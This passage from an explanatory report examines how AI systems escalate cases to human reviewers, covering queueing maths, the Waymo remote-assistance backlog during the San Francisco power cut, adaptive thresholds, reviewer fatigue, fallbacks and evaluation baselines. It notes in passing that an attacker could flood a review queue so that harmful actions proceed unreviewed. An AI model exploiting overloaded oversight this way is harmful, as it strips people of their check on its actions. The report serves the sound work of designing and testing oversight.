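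The formula assumes that cases arrive independently at a constant average rate, that the reviewer takes them in order without breaks, and that most reviews are short but a few are very long. It gives long-run averages, so a queue that starts empty each morning may not reach the longest of these waits before the day ends.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula:

wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + *v*) / 2 × average review time

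Here *v* measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their average). The table above uses a *v* of 1. If every review took exactly six minutes, *v* would be 0 and the waits would be half as long.

Greater variation in task times can lengthen waits even when the average task takes less time. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes 60 minutes by hand, and the time varies little (*v* = 0.10). With AI assistance, the average falls to 51 minutes, but *v* rises to 1.25 because the check sometimes misses an error that takes a long time to repair. If three tasks arrive every five hours, the average wait is about 50 minutes without AI and 60 minutes with it. An escalation system could have the same problem if its hardest cases take far longer than the rest.

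### Several reviewers

When reviewers share a queue, a case waits only if all of them are busy. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposed design for controlling AI agents, gives the standard formula for *k* reviewers:

wait = *P*<sub>wait</sub> / (*k*μ − λ)

*P*<sub>wait</sub> is the chance that every reviewer is busy when a new case arrives. The table compares one reviewer with ten reviewers who share a queue and receive ten times as many cases.

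| Utilisation | Average wait, one reviewer | Average wait, ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| 90% | 54 minutes | 4.0 minutes |
| 95% | 114 minutes | 9.9 minutes |

In the invented example, the 3,000 escalated cases take 200 hours a day, which would fill the eight-hour shifts of 25 people and leave no slack. With 28 people and a steady 375 cases an hour, they are busy 89% of the time and the average wait is about 37 seconds.

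A large team therefore needs little spare time, as long as any reviewer can take any case and cases arrive independently. Waymo's requests for help stopped arriving independently in December 2025.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before going. Waymo reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but sent so many requests that a backlog delayed the replies.

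Some Waymo cars stopped abruptly before intersections with their hazard lights blinking. Others stopped in the middle, and drivers had to swerve around them. One resident saw five crowding the intersection outside his home. Waymo suspended service that evening, told its cars to pull over, and brought them back to their depots in waves. Service resumed on Sunday afternoon. The Voice of San Francisco puts the total at almost 1,600 stoppages. Waymo had hundreds of cars in the city, so many must have stopped more than once.

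The surge also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for police and firefighters, according to the county transport authority, SFCTA. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called it 31 times and that at least one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

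### Why averages gave no warning

Independent requests for help rarely bunch together. If each of 1,000 cars has a 1% chance of asking for help in a given minute, an average of ten ask per minute, and more than 20 ask less than once every 500 minutes. But a power cut makes hundreds ask at once. Adding cars makes such shared-cause surges bigger, even though it makes independent requests more predictable.

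Such surges barely change long-run averages. If requests rose tenfold for five hours once a year, the yearly average would go up by about half a percent. A manager who staffed for the average, or even for the busiest ordinary hour, would have no reason to expect trouble. Other systems face similar risks. A faulty scanner update could blur images at every clinic at once, and a news event could fill a platform with posts unlike those its model was trained on.

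A short surge can also cause delays long after it ends. Suppose escalations in the invented system double to 750 for one hour. The 28 reviewers can handle 420, so 330 cases are waiting when the hour ends, and the last of them waits 47 minutes. Escalations then return to 375 an hour, only 45 fewer than the reviewers can handle, so the backlog takes over seven hours to clear. About 1,270 cases wait more than half an hour, and 1,000 of those arrive after the surge has ended.

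### Waymo's remedy and its critics

Waymo responded by reducing how often its cars request confirmation from people. A Waymo manager said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that the company can now tell its cars about a regional outage, and that they then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at traffic lights that have lost power. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and says they had worked in smaller outages.

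With this change, the cars decide cases they used to send to humans, so safety depends on how well they handle dark traffic lights alone. Waymo's account of the outage does not include how often a human assistant's answer had changed what a car did. If that almost never happened, the checks added delay and little safety, and dropping them was sensible. The change also addresses only one of the causes that can make many cars ask for help at once. According to KQED, a city supervisor has since sent a letter of inquiry about another traffic breakdown, which happened on 4 July 2026.

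Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He said the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake. An earthquake could block roads and cut phone networks as well as power, so advice about dark traffic lights would not be enough.

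Another possible cause, which Smith calls speculation in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, is that companies sort and assign requests poorly when there are more requests than people to handle them. This could create "spiraling delays" worse than the shortage alone would produce. Some Waymo cars were blocking others, so the order in which assistants helped them mattered. Helping the third car in a line does no good until the cars ahead of it can move.

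### Remote staff and new rules

As of February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a letter that it plans staffing by city, time of day and expected mileage, and that a reply takes seconds on average. The cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers. Assistants can take only the types of request they are certified for, and a specialised team in the United States handles collisions and calls from police, so not all 70 can take every request.

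Whether 70 is enough depends on how often the cars send requests for help. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often this happens, and all of them refused to answer, according to his office's 2026 report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The report also found no federal standards for remote assistance.

These invented request rates show how quickly spare capacity can run out. Suppose each answer takes 30 seconds, so 70 assistants can give 8,400 an hour. If each of the 3,000 cars asks once an hour, the assistants are busy 36% of the time. Then a power cut makes 800 cars in one city ask after every five minutes of driving. Requests jump to about 11,800 an hour, 40% more than the assistants can answer. A waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue stops growing once about a third of those 800 cars are standing still.

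California updated its rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026 (California Assembly Transportation Committee, 2026). Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and local emergency officials can electronically order cars out of an area (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). The rules also set training requirements for remote assistants and require more reporting of immobilised vehicles (Transport Topics, *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*). The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July (Digital Policy Alert, *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*). California will fine companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles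 block first responders*).

The 30-second limit applies to calls from people, not to requests from cars. A company could meet it by dedicating staff to the hotline and still leave its cars waiting. But the fines depend on how long a car stays in the way, which gives companies a reason to prevent such delays.

### Moving the bar for escalation

A system can also protect its reviewers from overload by escalating less when they are busy. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) gives a rule for this. It sets the cost of a review as a fee plus the cost of the delay that one more case causes for everyone behind it in the queue, rather than as a fixed amount. The system escalates a case when the expected cost of handling it without review is at least as high as this total.

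In their simulation, each case has a risk score *s* between 0 and 1, and a human review costs 2. Keeping a case costs 50*s*² when the model is working normally and 100*s*² when it has become unreliable, for example because the cases have changed since it was trained. The table adds two invented delay costs and shows the lowest risk score that leads to escalation.

| Cost of delay | Model working normally | Model unreliable |
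|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

As in the system of Saketos and colleagues, the threshold for sending a case to a human rises as the queue grows. It falls when the model becomes unreliable, because leaving any given case to the model is then more dangerous.

Wang and Rachev prove that the bar always rises as the queue grows, but falls for an unreliable model only under an extra condition. The condition is needed because an unreliable model will also send many more cases to reviewers soon, which makes each reviewer's time more valuable now. If the penalty for delay in the example jumped from 6 to more than 14 when the model became unreliable, the bar would rise above 0.40 instead of falling. The condition rules this out by requiring that the extra danger outweigh the extra delay.

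Adjusting the threshold for escalation can't make up for having too few reviewers. Suppose an organisation requires every case above a certain risk to go to a reviewer. If these cases arrive faster on average than reviewers can finish them, the queue will grow without limit unless the system breaks the rule by escalating only some of them, or none.

In the invented system, suppose that 375 cases an hour need review when the model works normally and 750 when it is unreliable, which is a fifth of the time. The average is 0.8 × 375 + 0.2 × 750, or 450 an hour. The 28 reviewers can handle only 420, so no rule is both safe and stable. With 31 reviewers, who can handle 465, such a rule exists. But stable means only that the queue doesn't grow forever, and it would still grow by 285 cases in every hour that the model was unreliable.

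The simulation, of a content moderation team, compared three rules.

| | Fixed bar | Bar moves with the queue | Bar moves with the queue and the model's reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total cost | 58.37 | 27.00 | 26.05 |
| Average queue | 0.22 | 5.78 | 6.14 |
| Severe error rate | 40.85% | 4.65% | 2.54% |

Almost all of the saving came from responding to the queue, but also responding to the model's reliability cut severe errors by nearly half. The fixed threshold may be an unfairly weak baseline. Wang and Rachev write that it leads to massive queues, but its average queue was close to zero and its error rate was very high, as if it had escalated almost nothing. They also give the team's capacity as 7.5 cases a minute, although five reviewers handling 1.2 cases a minute each would handle only 6. The direction of the results is plausible, but their sizes are not a good guide to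 what a real team would see.

Wang and Rachev also assume that reviewers are always right, however long the queue, and leave fatigue to later work. This assumption matters most when the model fails, because they then advise sending people many more cases. Zhang and colleagues' simulated reviewers became much less accurate in cases 51 to 100.

Changing the threshold for sending cases to humans also affects how to interpret an audit of the cases the system keeps. If the threshold rises every afternoon, the system keeps riskier cases then than in the morning, and a daily average hides the difference.

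### Daily limits on each reviewer

Some versions of learning to defer limit each person's workload. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* gives each agent a fixed share of the cases. It enforces a reviewer's share by subtracting a penalty from the reviewer's expected accuracy before comparing it with the model's. If the reviewer is 27, 12, 6 and 2 points more accurate than the model on four cases and can take only one, any penalty between 12 and 27 points sends only the 27-point case. The penalty goes up when the reviewer gets more than the fixed share, and down otherwise. But because the limit is a share, a reviewer gets three times as many cases when three times as many arrive.

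*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) sets workload limits while the system is running, so that they can reflect who is at work that day. The system then divides cases between the model and the reviewers to minimise the cost of errors within those limits. In tests with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts, it reduced that cost by 8.4% on average. The model also learns to decide every kind of case, including those it will probably escalate, so it is still usable when analysts are away.

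Deciding which cases to send to humans is easier when all the cases are known in advance than when they arrive one at a time. If a live system uses up its analysts' time on moderately hard cases in the morning, none is left for worse ones in the afternoon. The system therefore has to reserve some of their time based on a forecast of later cases, which can be wrong if a shared cause produces many hard cases at once.

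### Busy reviewers check less

Reviewers can also keep a queue short by reading less carefully. Bartolucci and Vivo show that this can be a rational response to congestion, without any laziness or overtrust in the AI. In their model, a reviewer glances at an AI's draft, estimates the risk that it contains an error, and decides how long to check it. Checking reduces the risk, with diminishing returns, but also delays everything else in the queue. The reviewer passes a draft without checking if its risk is below

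θ / (κ*K*)

where θ is the cost that an hour of checking imposes on the rest of the queue, κ is the reviewer's skill at finding errors, and *K* is the cost of an error that escapes.

In the paper's example, risky drafts become more common, checking takes longer, the queue grows and θ triples. The cut-off rises from a 10.6% risk of error to 32.9%, so the reviewer now approves a draft with a 25% risk without reading it. The reviewer also spends less time on drafts above the cut-off, because checking stops once the remaining risk falls to the cut-off. A draft with a 50% risk gets 13 minutes of checking instead of 46.

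This is a calculation, and real reviewers may respond more or less strongly. But it shows that a short queue is poor evidence that reviewers can handle the load. An operator who looks only at waiting times could see no problem while reviewers approve a third of their cases unread.

### When nobody answers in time

A review protects people only if it arrives while someone can still prevent or undo the harm. Besanson calls this period the *reversibility window*. In his example, an AI agent must wait for a manager's decision before placing a purchase order of €50,000 or more. If the manager doesn't decide within ten minutes, the system refuses the order.

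Besanson treats escalation as ineffective if the average wait is longer than the window, but some cases can miss the window even when the average wait is shorter. With ten reviewers at 90% utilisation, the average wait is 4 minutes, but about one case in eight would wait more than 10 minutes. An operator should therefore compare the window with the longest waits plus review time.

A fallback can refuse the action, keep waiting, or let the action proceed. The next table applies each option to the invented system after its one-hour surge, with a 30-minute limit. It assumes that 3.1% of cases are harmful, as on a normal day.

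| Fallback after 30 minutes | Result |
|---|---|
| Refuse | The system refuses about 120 cases, 116 of them harmless |
| Keep waiting | About 1,270 cases wait more than 30 minutes |
| Proceed | About 120 cases go ahead unreviewed, 4 of them harmful |

Refusing cases that reach the limit, or proceeding with them, affects far fewer cases than leaving them to wait, because either one shortens the queue for the rest. If 3.1% of cases are harmful, refusing does less harm than proceeding when a harmful action is more than about 31 times as bad as wrongly refusing a harmless one. A deleted database is probably that bad, unlike a delayed holiday photo.

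Besanson argues that a system should refuse actions when reviewers are too busy to check them. If it lets unreviewed actions proceed, the safeguard disappears under load, which may be when something has gone wrong. An attacker could also get a harmful action through by flooding the queue. But refusal can lengthen the queue, because people and agents may resubmit refused requests.

For some systems, every option carries risk, including waiting. A patient may get sicker before anyone reads the scan, and a car that stays still blocks the road. Smith argues that a car hardly deserves the industry's label for vehicles that need no human driver as backup if it simply pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, reports that a truck whose request gets no answer makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, but it gives no figures on how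 often this happens (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Markey's office objects that such plans assume the vehicle can find a safe place to stop without help.

Waymo's fix for traffic lights that are out is a form of proceeding by default. It is easier to defend than a rule that lets cars proceed whenever the human assistants are busy, because it covers one known situation that engineers can test in advance.

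### Limits further on

More reviewers won't help if the next stage is full. Suppose a screening programme recalls 100 patients a week and the clinic can see 80. The waiting list grows by 20 a week. After six months, 520 people are on it and a new patient waits six and a half weeks. If the programme hires more people to read scans, it can recall patients sooner, but those patients then wait longer for the clinic.

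In San Francisco, police and firefighters often had to move stalled cars. SFCTA reports that the city and Waymo agree there is an overreliance on these first responders. Waymo's staffing figures do not include the responders' time, which is especially scarce during a blackout.

Reviewed cases can also come back and add to the workload. Suppose a reviewer can finish 10 cases an hour and receives 9 new ones. If one review in ten leads to a complaint or correction that returns to the same queue, the total rises to 9/0.9, or 10 an hour, which fills the tenth of the reviewer's time that the new cases alone would have left free.

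### What a load test should report

A *load test* sends a system more cases than usual to find out when and how it fails. Engineers can replay old requests at higher speed to estimate waits, but only real reviewers can show how accuracy changes. The report should include:

- the number of reviewers on duty, by the types of case that each can take
- the size and length of the surge, and the shared cause that it imitates
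- the longest waits as well as the average, compared with the time in which someone can still prevent the harm
- the share of cases that reached the fallback, and what happened to them
- reviewers' sensitivity and false alarms at each level of load, measured with planted cases
- the error rate on cases that the system kept only because reviewers were busy
- the time needed to clear the backlog
- the load on later stages, including hotlines and outside services

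The test should include a surge large enough to make the system fail, because a smaller surge shows only that the limit is higher. It should also include a communications outage, when no reviewer can answer.

An AI system needs to be tested again when its operator adds specialists. Zhou, Zhang and Peng (2026, *Diagnosis and Recovery in AI Workflows with Scarce Expert Capacity*) simulated AI agents that can ask a specialist for help or first attempt a repair alone. When more specialists were available, the agents more often asked for help before attempting a repair. In other conditions, extra specialists can reduce the hours of help agents use. Past requests reflect the staffing at the time, so an operator who doubles the number of specialists cannot assume that their utilisation will halve.

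Koopman's criticism suggests that an operator should also set in advance the backlog at which it will stop accepting new work. A taxi service would then let cars finish their trips and park while it still has enough assistants to help them.

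## What the whole system should be compared with

Error rates, review times and load tests measure how a system performs. Deciding whether anyone should use it also requires knowing what would happen without it, because the same results can make a system look dangerous or valuable depending on the alternative.

### Five baselines

In the invented example, people reading all 10,000 cases would catch 85 of the 100 harmful ones. The system catches 83.7 if its reviewers have 90% sensitivity and 65.1 if they have 70%. Suppose the AI would catch 80 if it decided every case itself, without raising more false alarms than the system.

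Suppose today's service has 200 staff hours a day, the number needed to review the escalated cases. Reading every case would take 317 hours, so staff read a random 63% and let the rest through. They catch about 54 harmful cases.

| Baseline | Harmful cases caught | System with 90% reviewers | System with 70% reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read every case | 85 | 1.3 fewer | 19.9 fewer |
| AI decides every case | 80 | 3.7 more | 14.9 fewer |
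| Better of those two | 85 | 1.3 fewer | 19.9 fewer |
| Today's service | 53.7 | 30.0 more | 11.4 more |
| No service | 0 | 83.7 more | 65.1 more |

With 70% reviewers, the system is better than today's service, but the operator would catch more harm by letting the AI decide everything. A vendor could truthfully advertise the improvement without mentioning that the human reviewers make the result worse than it would be with the AI alone.

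Having people read every case is a fair baseline only if the organisation could pay for the extra 117 hours a day. Where nobody would otherwise look at the case, as for many people with diabetes in a country with few eye specialists, the system should be compared with no service. Even then, assuming that no cases would be found without the system may set the baseline too low, because some patients would see a doctor once their sight got worse.

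The AI-alone baseline needs a limit on false alarms. An AI that blocked every case it now escalates would catch 93 harmful cases, more than any arrangement in the table, but it would also block 2,907 harmless ones.

An evaluator should report at least how the whole system compares with today's service and with the AI alone. The first comparison shows whether adopting the system helps, and the second shows whether sending cases to people makes it safer.

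### Complementarity

Let *A*<sub>H</sub> be the accuracy of people alone, *A*<sub>M</sub> the accuracy of the model alone and *A*<sub>T</sub> the accuracy of the two together, all on the same cases. Complementarity means that

*A*<sub>T</sub> > max(*A*<sub>H</sub>, *A*<sub>M</sub>)

To improve on people working alone, the system only needs *A*<sub>T</sub> > *A*<sub>H</sub>. Steyvers and Kumar (2024) explain in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* why this is a weak test. If the AI is more accurate than the person, the system can pass when the person just copies the AI's answers, which raises the question of why a person is involved at all.

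For a system that divides cases, both comparisons have a simple form. With coverage *c*, and assuming that people judge a case equally well whether or not the system has selected it,

*A*<sub>T</sub> − *A*<sub>M</sub> = (1 − *c*) × (people's accuracy − model's accuracy on escalated cases)

*A*<sub>T</sub> − *A*<sub>H</sub> = *c* × (model's accuracy − people's accuracy on kept cases)

Complementarity requires the model to be better on the cases it keeps and people to be better on the cases it escalates. Suppose the model keeps 70% of cases and gets 99% of them right, where people would get 97%. On the 30% it escalates, people get 85% right and the model would get 70%. The system is 94.8% accurate, compared with 93.4% for people alone and 90.3% for the model alone.

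It is harder for the system to catch more harm than people would on their own. The invented system misses all 7 of the harmful cases it keeps, and people would catch some of them. On the cases it keeps, it can improve on people only by raising fewer false alarms. It can therefore catch more harmful cases overall only if reviewers do better on the escalated cases than they did when they read everything.

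### A meta-analysis of 106 experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examines how often complementarity appears, using 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means the combination scored 2.3 points lower.

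| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, decision tasks only | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, creation tasks only | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

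The typical combination of people and AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The gain over people may be exaggerated, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that researchers publish such gains more readily than failures. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the two.

Results were worse on decision tasks, in which people choose between fixed options, than on creation tasks such as writing or making images. Most escalated cases are decision tasks. Results also varied greatly between experiments, and showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

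The results of combining people and AI depended most on which did better alone. In one set of experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, people identified 81% of birds correctly, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the same kind of AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

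In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. The selection method may partly explain this, since the search terms included "assist", "aid" and "help" but not "defer" or "delegate", and the review excluded simulations, which are common in research on learning to defer. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate subtasks in advance. Their average *g* was +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a large gain or a sizeable loss.

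The average of −0.23 is therefore a poor forecast for a system that divides cases between the AI and a person. A person who receives advice can overrule the AI when it is correct, even on easy cases. When the system divides the cases, the AI decides the ones it keeps alone, so nobody can overrule its correct decisions or fix its wrong ones. The advice experiments are more relevant to escalated cases where the reviewer sees the AI's answer.

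The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn when to trust the AI. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same 74 studies. Only 10 gave participants the right answer after each case, and the typical study had a single session of 30 cases.

Compared with the better of the two, the average *g* was +0.12 with such feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. AI explanations without feedback were associated with a clear loss, at −0.31. No study had assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could explain these results. Reviewers in real systems get far more practice than 30 cases, but many never learn whether they were right.

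Complementarity does appear when researchers combine separate judgements from people and AI. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses found that mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than people or AI models alone, because the two make different errors. But this method needs at least one human diagnosis for every case, so it doesn't reduce the number of cases people must review.

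The whole system doesn't always have to beat the better of people alone and AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues accept people alone as a baseline when law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. They add that people can be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average. Anyone who defends an escalating system for that reason should count the serious errors separately, since average accuracy doesn't show them.

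### Predicting the best division of work

An operator could divide cases between the AI and human reviewers in too many ways to test each one on real reviewers. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) proposes measuring one curve and using it to calculate how each division would perform.

Suppose an AI estimates the probability *x* that a statement is true. If its estimates are calibrated and it picks the likelier answer, it is right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*), so an estimate of either 80% or 20% gives 80% accuracy. Let *V*(*x*) be the share of statements that people judge correctly when they see the estimate *x*. If only accuracy matters, the system should escalate a statement when

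*V*(*x*) > max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

The designer predicts the accuracy of any division by averaging the appropriate values over the statements, weighted by how often the AI gives each estimate. If people don't see the AI's estimates and are told only that 57% of the statements they receive are true, their predicted accuracy is *V*(0.57), or 64%.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they are told, not on the wording or on whether "57%" describes a single statement or the average of a varied group.

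Agarwal and colleagues tested this with statements based on Wikipedia, 65% of them true. They recruited members of the public online, paid them for accuracy, and let them look things up. In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements, with an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of the probability that each was true. When the AI's estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than they would have by following it.

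The best division was therefore to let the AI decide outside that range and escalate the rest. In the second stage, 2,000 new people tried five arrangements, with eight statements in each. The researchers registered the two-stage test in advance and added the exact arrangements to the plan after the first stage.

| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
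|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Share of all statements that are true | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People | AI's estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People | One of three rough estimates | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | Share of escalated statements that are true | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | AI's estimate | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

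The last column averages over all statements, including the ones that people spent no time on. The prediction in the second row is the score people got in the first stage.

GPT-4o alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, so both divided arrangements achieved complementarity. They beat the AI by only about 1.5 points, but they beat people alone by about 6 points and took around two-thirds less human time. Almost all the benefit came from dividing the statements, since showing people the AI's estimate on escalated statements added only 0.2 points, which could be chance.

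An earlier study of radiologists reached a similar conclusion. According to its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), cases should be assigned either to people or to AI, but rarely to people assisted by AI, unless radiologists can learn to use the AI's information better.

The largest prediction error, 1.6 points, was for people working without AI. They did better than predicted, probably because statements on which the AI was confident were also easier for people. The method ignores that overlap, which could be much larger in other tasks.

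The designer can reuse the curve when the AI improves. In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues combined it with estimates from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model at the time, with web access. The model alone was right 86.4% of the time. The best division of cases between the AI and people would escalate 13.9% of statements and raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people saw the AI's estimate and decided every case, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

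These figures for people are calculations, since nobody tested reviewers with the new model. When the researchers checked 20 of the new model's apparent errors, they found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels, so a difference of a few tenths of a point is too small to trust. The reviewers were also amateurs, and the calculation counts all mistakes equally, so a hospital would need its own curve and its own weighting of mistakes.

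### What escalation adds to the AI

Once a system is running, an evaluator can directly measure what escalation contributes. Palomba and colleagues treat escalation like a drug in a medical study. Its effect on each escalated case is the difference between the result with the reviewer's answer and the result with the answer the model would have given.

If the operator records both answers and later learns the right one, the operator doesn't need to estimate anything for those cases. Suppose a system escalates 300 of 1,000 cases.

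| | Model would have been right | Model would have been wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer right | 150 | 90 | 240 |
| Reviewer wrong | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 180 | 120 | 300 |

Escalation corrected 90 mistakes and introduced 30. Accuracy on escalated cases rose from 60% to 80%, an average effect of 20 points. Because 30% of cases were escalated, accuracy over all 1,000 cases rose by 0.3 × 20, or 6 points. Palomba and colleagues prove that this relation always holds, so a small rise in total accuracy can come from a large effect on the few cases that people see.

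In one test on hateful and offensive tweets, the model kept 90% of the tweets and escalated the rest to people, who were about 30 percentage points more accurate than the model on those tweets. This raised total accuracy by only about 3 points. With photographs of galaxies, the model was often more accurate than people, and escalating more than about 30% of the photographs made the results worse.

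The same method can show which groups benefit. On chest X-rays at 80% coverage, escalation raised accuracy on the escalated images by 26 points for men. The gain for women was smaller and could have been due to chance. Palomba and colleagues conclude that the system benefited men but not women, although the result for women doesn't rule out a benefit.

Sometimes the evaluator has only the reviewer's answers on escalated cases, perhaps because the system's owner will not disclose the model's. The evaluator can still compare cases just either side of the escalation threshold, since they should be nearly alike except for who decided them. If the threshold is 80% confidence, for example, cases at 79% can be compared with cases at 81%. Economists call this a *regression discontinuity design*.

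| Model's confidence | Who decided | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | Reviewer | 76% |
| 78–80% | Reviewer | 88% |
| 80–82% | Model | 81% |
| 98–100% | Model | 99% |

Reviewers appear to be 7 percentage points more accurate than the model on cases at the threshold, so raising the threshold slightly would improve accuracy. Under the rule for learning to defer, the extra reviews are worthwhile only if a mistake costs more than about 14 times as much as a review, because it takes about 14 reviews (1/0.07) to prevent one mistake.

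The 7 points apply only to cases near the threshold. In the 50–60% band, the model might have been right on 55% of cases, which would make escalation very useful, or on 80%, which would make it harmful. Reviewers might have got all of the highest-confidence cases right, or only 90%. The data near the threshold are compatible with every combination of these figures, so they cannot show whether the whole system beats AI alone or people alone.

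The estimate also assumes that people's accuracy and the model's accuracy would each change smoothly across the threshold. If a clinic retakes every scan below 80% confidence, for instance, the 7 points include the benefit of a clearer image. Evaluators can sometimes disprove this assumption but can never confirm it. They also need many cases near the threshold. Most of the estimates that Palomba and colleagues made this way on real data could have been due to chance.

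An operator can compare the system with AI alone by recording the model's answer on every escalated case, which is usually easy. Comparing it with people alone depends on how reviewers would have judged the cases that weren't escalated, so the operator has to send some of those to reviewers at random.

Both methods also assume that escalating one case does not change the result on another. This assumption fails when cases queue up or reviewers get tired. If reviewers are less accurate when 300 cases are escalated than when 200 are, the table of 300 cases is still an accurate record of what happened, but it cannot be used to predict the effect of moving the threshold. Palomba and colleagues leave the question of how escalation affects people's behaviour to later work.

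### Simulations that reuse old human decisions

Simulations of escalation, like the mammogram and ultrasound studies described earlier, reuse old human answers for the cases the system would escalate. They are cheap, put no patients at risk and let researchers try hundreds of thresholds on the same cases.

Much of the result is sound. The model's errors on the cases it keeps do not depend on reviewers, and the old answers are the right evidence for how people performed under the old system. But the result also assumes that reviewers would judge the escalated cases as they did before, and the experiments on reviewers' behaviour give good reason to doubt that.

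Agarwal and colleagues' data show how large the error can be. In one arrangement, they sorted statements into three groups and told people the AI's average estimate for each statement's group. For statements the AI considered probably false, reusing the answers of people who had worked without AI would have predicted 61% accuracy, but people who saw the group's estimate scored 73%. For the middle group, where the AI was unsure, the reused answers predicted 64%, as did the researchers' own method. The assumption may therefore do little harm when a system escalates only uncertain cases and gives reviewers no new information.

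Accounting for how people respond to the changed mix of cases can matter more when the system removes mostly one kind. Suppose the AI accepts statements it considers likely to be true and sends the rest to people without showing them its estimates. Reusing people's earlier answers gives a prediction that they would get 61.2% of the escalated statements right. Agarwal and colleagues' method predicts 65.3%, because people would know that fewer of the remaining statements were true. Both figures are only predictions, since they did not test this arrangement.

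If 30% of cases are escalated, a 4-point error in estimating reviewers' accuracy changes the estimate of overall accuracy by 1.2 points, nearly as much as the advantage over AI alone in their experiment. A simulation that finds a small advantage is therefore weak evidence of any advantage, and reviewers' accuracy could change in either direction.

Researchers can make a simulation more useful by reporting the reviewer accuracy at which its conclusion changes, such as the 91.4% sensitivity in the invented example. The operator can then test whether its reviewers reach that figure on escalated cases. A randomised trial, like the one in mammography screening, doesn't need to assume a level of reviewer accuracy because reviewers work under the new system.

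### Should teams be the standard unit of evaluation?

*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field should prioritize testing people and AI together. Developers improve what benchmarks measure, but most benchmarks measure AI working alone and seldom reward a model for asking a useful question, admitting doubt or adapting to its user. The paper cites work by Bansal and colleagues in which making an AI more accurate on its own could make the human-AI team perform worse, because people found it harder to predict when the AI would fail.

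One proposed initial benchmark uses real software problems. Some developers would work alone and others with an AI, either at the same time or in turns, and the AI would also work alone. The solo results would provide the baselines for testing complementarity, meaning whether developers and the AI do better together than either does alone. A study of only assisted developers would lack these baselines.

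Human studies are slow, expensive and hard to repeat, since people differ in skill and motivation. A laboratory that releases several models a year cannot run a large trial of each. Kulveit and colleagues answer this practical objection by proposing three levels of testing. Cheap tests of the AI alone would screen every version, simulated people would help developers refine promising ones, and real people would test systems close to deployment. They concede that simulated people probably show too little fatigue and bias, which are among the main things to measure when evaluating a system that escalates cases to humans.

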